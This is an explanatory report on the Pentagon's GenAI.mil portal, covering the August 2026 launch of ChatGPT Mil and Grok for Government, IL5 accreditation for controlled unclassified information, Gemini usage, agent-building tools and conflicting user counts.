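# ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal

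## What GenAI.mil is and what changed on August 31, 2026

GenAI.mil is a website where people who work for the US Department of Defense can use commercial generative AI, software that writes text or computer code in response to typed requests. The department opened the site on December 9, 2025 with only a government edition of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, which supplies the Grok models that Elon Musk's xAI brought to the department. Officials had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms kept it off the portal.

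The portal serves unclassified work only. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said the department also intended to put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

### The portal and the people who may use it

GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok side by side, none of them built by the military. Users can put the same question to each model. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, written for the department's own news service, Lopez describes this as getting a first, second and third opinion.

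Some personnel had generative AI before the portal existed. Mazol recalled about 80,000 users at the start of the second Trump administration, using what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. By July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the department's use of data and AI, was also supplying commercial models through several narrower routes, including an Army workspace for headquarters staffs and data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. GenAI.mil mainly widened access by giving the whole workforce a single web address.

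The CDAO runs the portal with the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, a post Emil Michael held when the portal opened. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team inside that office, led the launch, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

Service members, civilian employees and contractors may all use GenAI.mil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened it to them in a memo of December 9, 2025, and told them to start using it immediately, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). Users need a common access card (the department's standard electronic identity card) and a connection to the department's nonclassified network. When they opened the site, they saw a green banner on what they could and could not share and a reminder to double-check the answers, according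 to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025).

The department put its workforce at 3 million in its releases, or "more than 3 million" in the two from August. In some statements it applied that number to "military and civilian personnel", which may or may not include contractors, whereas Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, included contractors in the total. Any figure for the percentage of the workforce that uses GenAI.mil is therefore uncertain.

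### Why the department has two names

Announcements about GenAI.mil come from the "Department of War", but the laws governing the institution call it the Department of Defense. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14347 on September 5, 2025 to bring back the older name, which dates from 1789. He argued that it better conveyed a willingness to fight and win wars. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), makes "Department of War" a secondary title that officials may use in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and executive-branch documents without statutory force. Where a statute refers to the Department of Defense, that remains the legally controlling name until the law changes.

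Only Congress can make that change, and it has taken steps towards it. The House passed a defense bill containing the new name on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212, according to the Associated Press's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar provision, but in late October the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was still urging lawmakers to keep it in the final bill, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill of mid-November, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), uses the legal name in its title. Both names, and "the Pentagon", after the headquarters building, refer to the same department.

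### What users may put into the tools

All three products have accreditation for "CUI at IL5", a phrase that recurs in nearly every official statement about the portal.

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. For example, a roster of soldiers' names and Social Security numbers is CUI because privacy law covers it, but the department's public press release announcing ChatGPT Mil is not.

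The department uses Impact Levels to set how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for unclassified data, and Vincent describes it as covering systems built to store and process sensitive information that is not public. Classified material, such as a secret war plan, is not allowed on GenAI.mil.

Accreditation is the official decision that a system may handle data of a given level. ChatGPT received it after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Accreditation covers data protection, not accuracy, so an accredited chatbot can keep a personnel file safe and still summarize it wrongly.

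### The two releases of August 31

The department announced the new tools in two releases on the same Monday. The releases share much of their text. Both describe their product as "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use" and as having IL5 accreditation for CUI, and their closing paragraphs are almost identical.

In the Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil, officials promised a familiar commercial product in a secure environment. They named chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up for particular tasks) as its core features and said more would follow, without giving dates. The product is intended for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials also described it as built to serve the entire workforce, a claim about capacity rather than expected use.

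The Department of War release on Grok for Government is more ambitious in tone. Officials promised "immediate productivity gains" and faster, more precise missions, though their examples were office work, such as market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management for logisticians. They gave no measurements of these gains. They also presented Grok as a remedy for vendor lock, meaning dependence on one supplier that makes switching slow or costly.

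Neither release includes a price. The nearest public figure is the $200 million ceiling on each of the contracts that OpenAI, xAI and two other companies won in 2025, but actual spending may be far lower. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department committed just under $2 million when OpenAI received its award. That award had an estimated completion date of July 2026, a month before ChatGPT Mil went live. Officials called the launch the "adoption phase" of a partnership dating from 2025, so presumably the department either extended that contract or moved to a new one, but officials did not say which.

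The model version is also missing from the releases. OpenAI and its competitors sell several models of differing ability at once and replace them often. "ChatGPT" and "Grok" are product names, so readers can't tell from the releases alone whether personnel have the newest model or one that the public used a year earlier.

The department also left out the contract terms, perhaps the most consequential gap, since it and Anthropic fell out over such terms. OpenAI wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published in February, that its safeguards on the portal would support "all lawful uses". It also promised to keep the data inside the government environment and not to train its public or commercial models on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated the assurance about training in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* when ChatGPT Mil launched. The department's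 release on Grok contains no equivalent assurance.

Officials also did not mention in either release that the tools can produce false statements. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*, noted the same omission in February, when the department first announced that ChatGPT was coming. Trade coverage did not always supply the missing information. The report in MeriTalk, a government technology publication, follows the department's wording closely and adds nothing on price, version or terms.

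### From the first contracts to the launch

The main dates are these:

- July 14, 2025: the CDAO announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
- December 9, 2025: GenAI.mil opens with Gemini for Government.
- December 22, 2025: the department signs an agreement with xAI to bring Grok to the portal.
- February 9, 2026: the department announces a partnership with OpenAI to bring in ChatGPT.
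- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government go live.

OpenAI's contract became public in June 2025, a month before the other three. CDAO (2025) described the purpose of the four awards as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps towards a goal with less human direction than a chatbot needs. The awards were therefore not simply for supplying a chatbot to everyone. The portal came five months later, and Google Cloud (2025) announced that the CDAO had chosen Gemini as the first product on it.

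After that, the additions took longer than the announcements suggested. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* set a target of "early 2026" for Grok, which arrived more than eight months after the agreement. The same December announcement also promised live information from X, Musk's social network. The August release does not mention this feature, and it is unclear whether the department dropped or postponed it. The department was more careful with ChatGPT, giving no launch date in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Personnel waited a little under seven months for it.

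Because of the long gap between announcement and launch, some press reports from June 2026 make the common error of describing ChatGPT and Grok as already running on GenAI.mil, when the department had only announced them. In mid-June, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, described the portal as powered by Google Gemini. New models were still only planned on July 2, according to the headline of Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The department dated both launches to August 31.

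The confusion is understandable given how the companies announced their plans. In February, OpenAI said it was "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil", when Google's model was the only one there. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) announced that the department had "selected" xAI's systems for the portal, which a reader could mistake for a launch.

On the day Grok arrived, the department reported 1.7 million unique users, meaning people who had used GenAI.mil at least once. All of them had started using it when Gemini was the only model available.

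## How a commercial chatbot is cleared for sensitive data

Department employees may not put CUI into the public version of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. A defense official told Tucker that such information "cannot be on a commercial model". GenAI.mil offers government versions, and each needed approval under the department's security rules for cloud services, meaning software or storage that a supplier runs and customers use over a network. The same rules cover much simpler products, such as the document-signing service DocuSign, which is approved for IL4 according to the department's DoD Cyber Exchange website. The rules therefore deal mainly with where data goes and who can reach it.

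### The four impact levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, writes the rules. In DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), information falls into four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow from its exposure, alteration or loss. These were the levels in January 2025:

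| Level | Information it permits | Who may share the cloud | Supplier staff who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and some internal information of low sensitivity that is not CUI | Anyone, including the public | People of any nationality |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | Mainly US government bodies and companies that support them | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
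| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal agencies and contractors on secret networks | US citizens only |

A press release could go on an IL2 service, while a secret war plan would need IL6. Both IL4 and IL5 allow CUI, and the official responsible for the data decides whether IL4 is enough, unless a law or regulation requires a higher level. Unclassified national security systems, which handle matters such as intelligence or the command of forces, must use IL5 or higher. An IL5 portal can therefore serve offices with stricter requirements as well as those with ordinary CUI, which is presumably why the department chose that level for GenAI.mil.

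Approval at one level also covers the levels below it, but not those above. The department's planned chatbots for secret networks will need IL6 approval and separate hardware. DISA's levels do not cover top secret data.

DISA has revised the guide since then, most recently on June 30, 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells compliance reviews, describes that revision as limited, apart from tougher requirements for supplier staff.

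### What IL5 adds to the government-wide baseline

Clearance builds on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the standard security check for cloud services across the federal government. Its baselines are lists of required safeguards, such as strong login methods and regular scans for weaknesses. A service that meets FedRAMP's Moderate baseline can hold IL2 data without further testing by the department. For IL5, a supplier must meet the stricter High baseline and then a set of military requirements that DISA calls FedRAMP+. FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026 and now calls its authorizations "certifications", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

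At IL5, DISA requires hardware physically separate from any that serves companies, the public, or state and local governments, though other federal agencies may share the department's machines. In an ordinary commercial cloud, many companies share the same machines, and only software keeps their data apart. IL5 data must also stay under US jurisdiction. DISA said in January 2025 that it was reviewing this part of the guide, so the details may have changed.

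The department also routes traffic from its unclassified network to the cloud through a guarded gateway. DISA expects the service to keep working if the department cuts its internet connection during a conflict. A chatbot would presumably lose web search but should still answer questions.

The rules on supplier staff have changed most, because Microsoft found a way around them. It used engineers in China to maintain department systems for nearly a decade, ProPublica found in 2025. US-based "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the expertise to do it well. In September 2025 the department banned China-based staff from this work. It still allowed engineers from "non-adversarial countries" to work under escort, but required technically qualified escorts and detailed logs of the engineers' work. Three months later Trump signed a law that denies people from China, Russia,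 Iran and North Korea access to the department's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. Google, which supplies Gemini, told ProPublica that it had no escort program and that its staff on sensitive systems met US location, citizenship and clearance requirements.

According to InfusionPoints, the June 2026 revision requires every supplier employee with access to an IL4, IL5 or IL6 system to have at least a Tier 3 investigation, the kind that DISA links to a secret clearance. Under the January 2025 rules, the investigation required for IL5 depended on the employee's job and whether they could reach customer data.

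### Who grants the approval

Under the 2025 guide, a commercial service usually reaches IL5 in five steps:

1. A part of the department sponsors the service.
2. An independent assessor with FedRAMP accreditation tests it against the government-wide and military requirements.
3. DISA's cloud security staff review the assessor's report and judge the overall risk.
4. A senior DISA official grants a "provisional authorization" on behalf of the department's chief information officer.
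5. An official from the organization that will use the service accepts the remaining risk and issues an "authority to operate".

In the last two steps, DISA decides whether a service is secure enough for data of a given level, and the organization decides whether to trust it with its own data. If the whole department will use a service, a single authority to operate can cover everyone. In the August releases, officials called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government "accredited" without saying which of these documents each product has.

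A provisional authorization covers only one service, so the approval of ChatGPT Mil does not extend to the public ChatGPT or to OpenAI's other products. A chatbot that runs on another company's approved cloud benefits from that cloud's safeguards but still needs its own approval. OpenAI wrote in February that its system would run in "authorized government cloud infrastructure" but did not name the operator.

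To keep the approval, suppliers must undergo yearly assessments, scan for weaknesses every month and give the department 30 days' notice of significant changes. DISA can revoke an authorization if they fall short. AI companies often replace their models. A new model would probably count as a significant change if it affected the security of the service, but a change that only made the answers better or worse might not.

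### Building and testing the separate environment

Officials described the process less formally to Tucker in an August 31 report that Defense One and Nextgov carried. Work on a version of ChatGPT for CUI began in February, and OpenAI had expected to deploy it in early July. A defense official said the department had to build it in an environment separate from the commercial model.

A former defense official who worked on such tests called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find enough computing power, track users and their security conditions, and compile the data the model will use. They also try to anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds this environment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and code security, looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

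This differs somewhat from the written procedure, in which the supplier normally provides the service and DISA assesses it. The two accounts may describe different layers, with OpenAI supplying the chatbot and DISA preparing the environment it runs in. The NSA's role also seems broader than in the 2025 guide, where it mainly evaluates how suppliers manage encryption keys. That evaluation alone takes at least three months. However, the former official was speaking about frontier models in general, and Tucker's report does not cover the testing of Grok.

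### What happens to an uploaded file

Suppose a supply clerk has a maintenance report on a fleet of trucks. The report is marked CUI, and the clerk wants ChatGPT Mil to list the parts that failed most often.

The clerk should first remove personal details, such as a mechanic's name and Social Security number. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a January message to personnel, says GenAI.mil is approved for CUI but not for personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified information. Navy guidance also bans personal and health data, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The Marine Corps issued its message before ChatGPT and Grok arrived, but the message applies the limit to the whole platform, so the rule probably extends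 beyond the Marines and to all three models.

The ban can be confusing because much personal information, such as a roster of Social Security numbers, is also CUI. DISA warns in its guide that some types of CUI may need a further assessment, such as one for privacy, in addition to the provisional authorization. Permission also varies by tool. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* allows personal information in the Department of Homeland Security's chatbot but does not list it among the data allowed in the Army's CamoGPT or the Air Force's NIPRGPT.

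Once the clerk uploads the report, it travels over the department's unclassified network and through the gateway to the government cloud. ChatGPT Mil processes it there and returns an answer. The portal keeps chat histories, according to the U.S. Marine Corps, so the exchange may remain available after the clerk logs off. Neither OpenAI's February announcement nor the department's August release gives a date for deleting these histories.

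Users of the public ChatGPT can't see the report, because it stays in the government environment. Government investigators may be able to see it, since DISA requires suppliers to be able to isolate an organization's data for authorized officials to examine. The supplier's staff normally have no permission to read customer files, but DISA acknowledges that they could gain access through their duties. One safeguard is to encrypt stored files with keys that only the department holds. If a service can't support that, department officials may accept the risk after an analysis. The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil does not mention encryption keys.

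OpenAI should not use the report to train the ChatGPT that the public uses. DISA bars suppliers from using department data for any purpose outside their contracts, and OpenAI has promised not to train its "public or commercial models" on it. That promise does not explicitly rule out training a government-only model, although OpenAI did not announce any plan to do so. The Department of War announced no such promise for Grok. If the clerk chose Grok, DISA's rule would still apply, and whether the report could be used for training would depend on the supplier's contract.

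If the clerk uploaded a secret document by mistake, the department would treat it as a "data spill", which both the user's organization and the supplier must report immediately. If the department controls the encryption keys, it can make the stored copy unreadable by destroying the relevant key.

### What accreditation does not test

Accreditation reduces security risks but does not remove them. It relies partly on what suppliers disclose. Microsoft's 2025 security plan for the Pentagon did not mention its China-based engineers, according to ProPublica. When the NSA evaluates encryption services, it prefers to test them directly but can accept the supplier's word if testing isn't feasible. Outsiders may also have trouble checking the results. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* said that the accreditation details of that chatbot, which also had IL5, were CUI.

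DISA's assessors check confidentiality, integrity and availability, so their review doesn't cover accuracy. Integrity here means protecting data from improper changes, not giving correct answers. The U.S. Marine Corps warned users that generative AI may produce "inaccurate, biased, or incomplete information" and made them accountable for anything they create with it. Semper Admin Portal's *Practical AI Use for Marines* adds outdated information to these problems. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* also separates data security, which it lists first, from other concerns.

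The department's publicity can obscure this distinction. In its December 2025 release, the Department of War described the portal's tools as certified and "secure for operational use". In the next sentence, it claimed that Gemini's use of Google Search dramatically reduced the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That claim may be true, but it concerns accuracy rather than security, and the department gave no figures for it.

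IL5 also does not show that a chatbot suits a particular job. DISA leaves organizations to choose a cloud service that meets their needs, and on GenAI.mil individual employees make much of that choice. The supply clerk is allowed to put the truck report into ChatGPT Mil because the service has IL5, but still has to check the list against the report to find out whether the chatbot counted the failed parts correctly.

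## Gemini for Government, the only model for nine months

For almost nine months, Gemini for Government was the only option on GenAI.mil. Google sells it to federal agencies as a package of its cloud, AI models and tools for automating tasks. Most of what officials have disclosed about use of the portal, including nearly all user counts, dates from this period.

### What Gemini offered

At launch, the Department of War listed three features: conversation in ordinary language, retrieval-augmented generation, and grounding in Google Search.

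In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a set of documents, such as files the user has uploaded, for passages relevant to the question. It then gives the model those passages along with the question, and the model bases its answer on them. For example, an officer could upload a long travel regulation and ask which receipts to keep, and the answer should come from the regulation rather than from the model's training data. Grounding in Google Search works in much the same way but uses web pages. Both methods make answers easier to check, but the search can miss the right passage, or the model can misinterpret it.

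In his launch email, which Lopez quoted, Hegseth also mentioned "deep research", in which the model runs a series of searches on one question and writes up the results at length.

Google Cloud suggested mostly clerical uses, such as summarizing policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and pulling key terms from statements of work (documents that set out what a contractor must do). Its most military example was a risk assessment for operational planning. According to Lopez, when a user asked Gemini how it would help the department, it produced a more ambitious list that included analysis of satellite images and security checks on computer code. But a chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, and the uses that officials later publicized were nearly all office work.

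Google also promised never to train its public models on the department's data, which is slightly narrower than OpenAI's later promise.

The department kept Gemini fairly current. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that all users got Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model, in April 2026, after several weeks with a preview version. Karen Dahut, chief executive of Google Public Sector, said the department's users were only eight weeks behind commercial customers. She credited Google's choice to adapt its commercial cloud for government through software instead of building physically separate data centers, which she said sped up accreditation. This seems to conflict with DISA's January 2025 guide, which requires separate hardware at IL5. Google may reserve particular machines for government inside its ordinary data centers, or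 DISA may have accepted some other arrangement.

### The agent builder

On March 10, 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which lets users describe a task in plain English and builds an AI agent to carry out the steps, with no programming required. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a post on Google's blog, gives examples such as listing the action items from a team call and drafting award submissions for employees. Google also supplied eight ready-made agents. One could check a proposed action against the national defense strategy, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*.

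On April 23 Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering office, said personnel had used the tool to build 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Google had announced the tool six weeks earlier, so Glassman was probably counting from a later, wider release. By late June, CDAO (2026) put the number in the "hundreds of thousands".

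These agents can be modest. One Army brigade has offered to share its agents' "instruction fields" with other contracting offices, and much of an agent's usefulness may come from such saved instructions. Many agents seem to have had little use. In May the research and engineering office reported more than 870,000 agent sessions, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about nine sessions per agent if there were still only 100,000 agents, and fewer if there were more. Many were presumably experiments, soon dropped. In September Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, Harper reported.

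### What personnel have used it for

The Army brigade just mentioned, the 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, put three agents into service on April 8, 2026. One helps produce market research reports, another drafts performance work statements, which describe the results a contractor must deliver, and the third reviews those statements. In *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*, an article on DVIDS, the military's media service, the brigade credited the agents with faster work and better compliance with regulations but gave no figures.

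The team of Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, gave Nextgov two other examples, with figures but less detail. At Navy Recruiting Command, one user built an automated database for managing personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years, and the team estimated that this saved 10 weeks of labor annually. The "several years" is presumably also an estimate, since nobody built the same database without Gemini. At the Defense Logistics Agency, a laboratory director cut the time needed to draft statements of work from weeks to hours, which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding.

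Officials have talked most about reports to Congress. The department sent about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary, said that an employee could load the relevant papers into the portal and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. He was speaking as an imagined employee when he made the remark, quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, so it is unclear whether anyone timed a real report.

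If the number is right and each of 1,400 reports a year took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours, about what 130 people work in a year. That would matter to the offices that write the reports, but it is a tiny share of the labor of 3 million people.

Glassman was referring to a real report, though he did not name it. The team responsible was short of staff after a resignation program had thinned the workforce and the war with Iran had added to its work. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not mention any reaction from Congress.

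The portal also took over GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents that had been part of the separate War Data Platform. The CDAO announced that the tool would move to GenAI.mil on June 26, 2026. Stanley said the move would simplify access by putting the tool where all employees could open it. According to the CDAO, GAMECHANGER often cuts research from months to hours, but that claim is about a tool that predates the portal. The CDAO did not say in the announcement whether Gemini would now run the searches.

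Glassman warned that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what the department gained when it replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. That is fair for the department as a whole, but single tasks are easier to measure. An office that writes similar statements of work every month could write some with Gemini and some without, record how long each took, and have a reviewer grade them without knowing which ones used Gemini.

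### The services and the task force

The armed services had their own chatbots when GenAI.mil opened. Within two months, five of the six had made the portal their preferred system, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Marine Corps announced the choice in a message in January, and the Army, Air Force and Space Force followed with social media posts later that month. In early February, a Navy spokesperson called the portal the "mandated platform" for all users in the Department of the Navy.

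The Air Force began retiring NIPRGPT, its in-house chatbot, but the Army kept some access to its existing models. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, but its personnel could reportedly still open GenAI.mil on their government devices.

Kliger called the growth "organic" and said the department did not prescribe how people used the tools. But Hegseth had told everyone to start using the portal immediately, and Glassman said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. The user counts therefore reflect orders as well as the product's appeal, and some people may have logged in once only because Hegseth told them to.

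Training reached far fewer people. The department offered it free from the start, and Google ran regular sessions and office hours with the CDAO, but early users still complained about the training. In June Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up and there was a waiting list. The sign-ups equaled about 3% of the users he reported at the time.

In May 2026 the CDAO set up the GenAI.mil Task Force to bring the tools into military units as well as offices. The task force is a 180-day pilot under two captains, Anthony McHugh of the Air Force and Ryan Hetrick of the Army, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026). It places technical experts in operational units to work out how AI could fit into the units' routines. If the 180 days began with the announcement, they ended in mid-November.

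The task force's first known postings were at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, Collins (2026) reported in July that the research and engineering office said the experts were there to cut workflows "from days to minutes". The office did not name the workflows, so it is hard to tell whether the time saved was in planning operations or in paperwork. Hetrick also said the task force had come first among 57 teams at a software-building contest, though that result is little evidence about the units its members were sent to help.

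### How many people use the portal

Officials have used "users" to mean unique, weekly or daily users. A sergeant who logged in once in December 2025 and never returned still counts as a unique user in September 2026, but not as a weekly or daily one. The number of unique users therefore never falls, even if people lose interest and the weekly and daily numbers drop.

The usual starting point for measuring growth is 80,000 users, a figure that covers the older in-house models, not GenAI.mil. Mazol dated it to January 2025 and Michael to December 2025. The same figure appears in the headline of *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (Albon, 2024), which was about NIPRGPT alone. The match may be a coincidence, but the CDAO had opened several more routes to commercial AI by mid-2025, so the number of users just before the portal opened was probably higher. Constantin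 mistook the 80,000 for the portal's own users at launch, which makes the portal's growth look steeper than it was.

GenAI.mil grew fastest in its first weeks. Dahut reported 500,000 users within a week and 1 million within a month. The second figure is slightly too high, since Glassman put the count at roughly 800,000 on January 9, exactly a month after the launch, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon’s Generative AI Push is ‘Game-Changing,’ Official Says* (2026). Kelly's "just over one month" fits that count better. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the highest count so far.

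| Date of report | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9, 2026 | About 800,000 | Unique users | Glassman, in GovCIO Media & Research |
| February 2 | 1.1 million | Unique users | An official, in DefenseScoop |
| February 9 | Over 1 million | Unique users | Department of War |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | Glassman, in DefenseScoop |
| April | Over 1.3 million | People actively using it | Kliger, in Nextgov |
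| May 22 | 1.3 million | Users | CDO Magazine |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | Michael, in DefenseScoop |
| June 23 | Over 1.6 million | People who "have used" it | CDAO |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| August 31 | 1.7 million | Unique users | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it | Mazol, in Harper |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People using it nearly every day | Mazol, in Harper |
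| September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Growth slowed in the spring, picked up between late May and early July, and then almost stopped until the new models arrived.

Michael's claim that 1.5 million people use the portal "every day" is almost certainly wrong. The figure falls between the totals for May and late June, and the CDAO described the June total as people who "have used" the portal. Constantin nevertheless reported 1.5 million "daily users".

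The number of prompts, or requests that users type, is also evidence against Michael's version. The department had recorded about 57 million by late May, after some 24 working weeks, which averages a little under half a million per working day. The average number of daily users could not have been higher than that, even if each typed only one prompt a day. Use would have had to at least triple within about three weeks to reach 1.5 million people a day. The 57 million prompts came from 1.3 million users, or about 44 per person since the launch. The CDAO history page gives a similar ratio, with nearly 40 million prompts and 1 million users.

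Mazol's numbers from September are more plausible. If 1.7 million of 3 million people have tried the portal, that is about 57% of the workforce. Mazol roughly estimated that half a million people use it almost daily, which would be about 29% of those who have tried it and 17% of the workforce. Glassman doubted that use would ever reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics and others who do not work at a desk.

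The count of more than 2 million users in one week conflicts with Mazol's total, which was only two days older. Anyone who used the portal that week also counts toward the total, so the weekly number can't be higher. Mazol may have repeated an old figure, since the department had been giving roughly 1.7 million since early July. New users alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Even if all 1.7 million earlier users had returned that week, the portal would have needed another 300,000 people to reach 2 million. If only half had returned, it would have needed 1.15 million new users, and almost the entire workforce would have tried it by then.

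The weekly number may also count some people more than once. From August 31 a person could use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok in the same week, and would be counted three times if each model's users were counted separately. The department has not confirmed this. Until it explains the weekly number, Mazol's half a million is the safer estimate of how many people rely on the portal.

As of early December 2026, no newer total and no breakdown by model appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many people stayed with Gemini and how many moved to ChatGPT or Grok.

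## ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the department

ChatGPT Mil became available to personnel on August 31, 2026, more than 14 months after OpenAI won its pilot contract with the department. In that time, the company also agreed to supply models for classified networks. Press coverage often discusses the terms of that agreement as if they applied to all of OpenAI's military work.

### From the pilot contract to the launch

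When OpenAI (2025) announced the pilot on June 16, 2025, it described mostly administrative work. The company would help the department find and test uses for frontier models, such as improving how military families get health care, examining purchasing data, and supporting cyber defense, under a contract capped at $200 million. The Department of War's contract notice more broadly covered prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

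OpenAI said at the time that every use had to fit its usage policies. When it announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, it did not mention those policies and instead promised to support "all lawful uses."

According to HigherGov, which tracks government contracts, the department extended the pilot by a year, to June 15, 2027. The launch therefore fell within the extended contract, although the department has not said whether that contract pays for ChatGPT Mil. HigherGov also lists a potential value of only $1,999,999, which is probably the amount initially committed rather than the ceiling.

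On June 16, 2026, Mohammed Husain, who leads some of OpenAI's cyber work, told a conference that he expected ChatGPT Mil to go live "extremely soon", with an announcement in early July, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). The product arrived about eight weeks late. Neither OpenAI nor the department publicly blamed the security testing for the delay.

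### What the launch version offers

The four core features are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. In chat, a user types requests and the model replies, so the user can ask for a summary of a policy and then for a shorter one. With files, the user adds a contract or a spreadsheet and the model uses it to answer questions.

The projects feature keeps related files and conversations together. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that this would help with projects lasting months. Someone planning an exercise could upload the documents in January and continue working with them in March.

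A custom GPT stores instructions, and often reference files, for a recurring task. A travel office could write its rules into one, so employees would only need to enter their trip details. Google's Agent Designer serves a similar purpose for Gemini users.

Vincent's source also described an "Offline Search" feature that gives detailed citations and can take in new information when refreshed. The name suggests it searches a stored collection instead of the live web. If so, its answers could be out of date between refreshes.

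The Department of War did not name the features it promised for later or say whether personnel would get ChatGPT Work, a tool OpenAI had released to the public in July.

The department did not name the underlying model, but Vincent's source said that personnel had "5.4 Terra" at launch and would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra. The source may have mistakenly applied the Terra name to the older model, since Terra is one of three versions of GPT-5.6 and Defense One called the earlier model just GPT-5.4.

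The same source wrongly called GPT-5.6 Terra OpenAI's "most advanced model". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sol is the most powerful version, Luna is for speed, and Terra is a compromise for everyday work. OpenAI released all three broadly on July 9. If the source was right about the launch version, personnel started with an older model more than seven weeks after its successor's public release.

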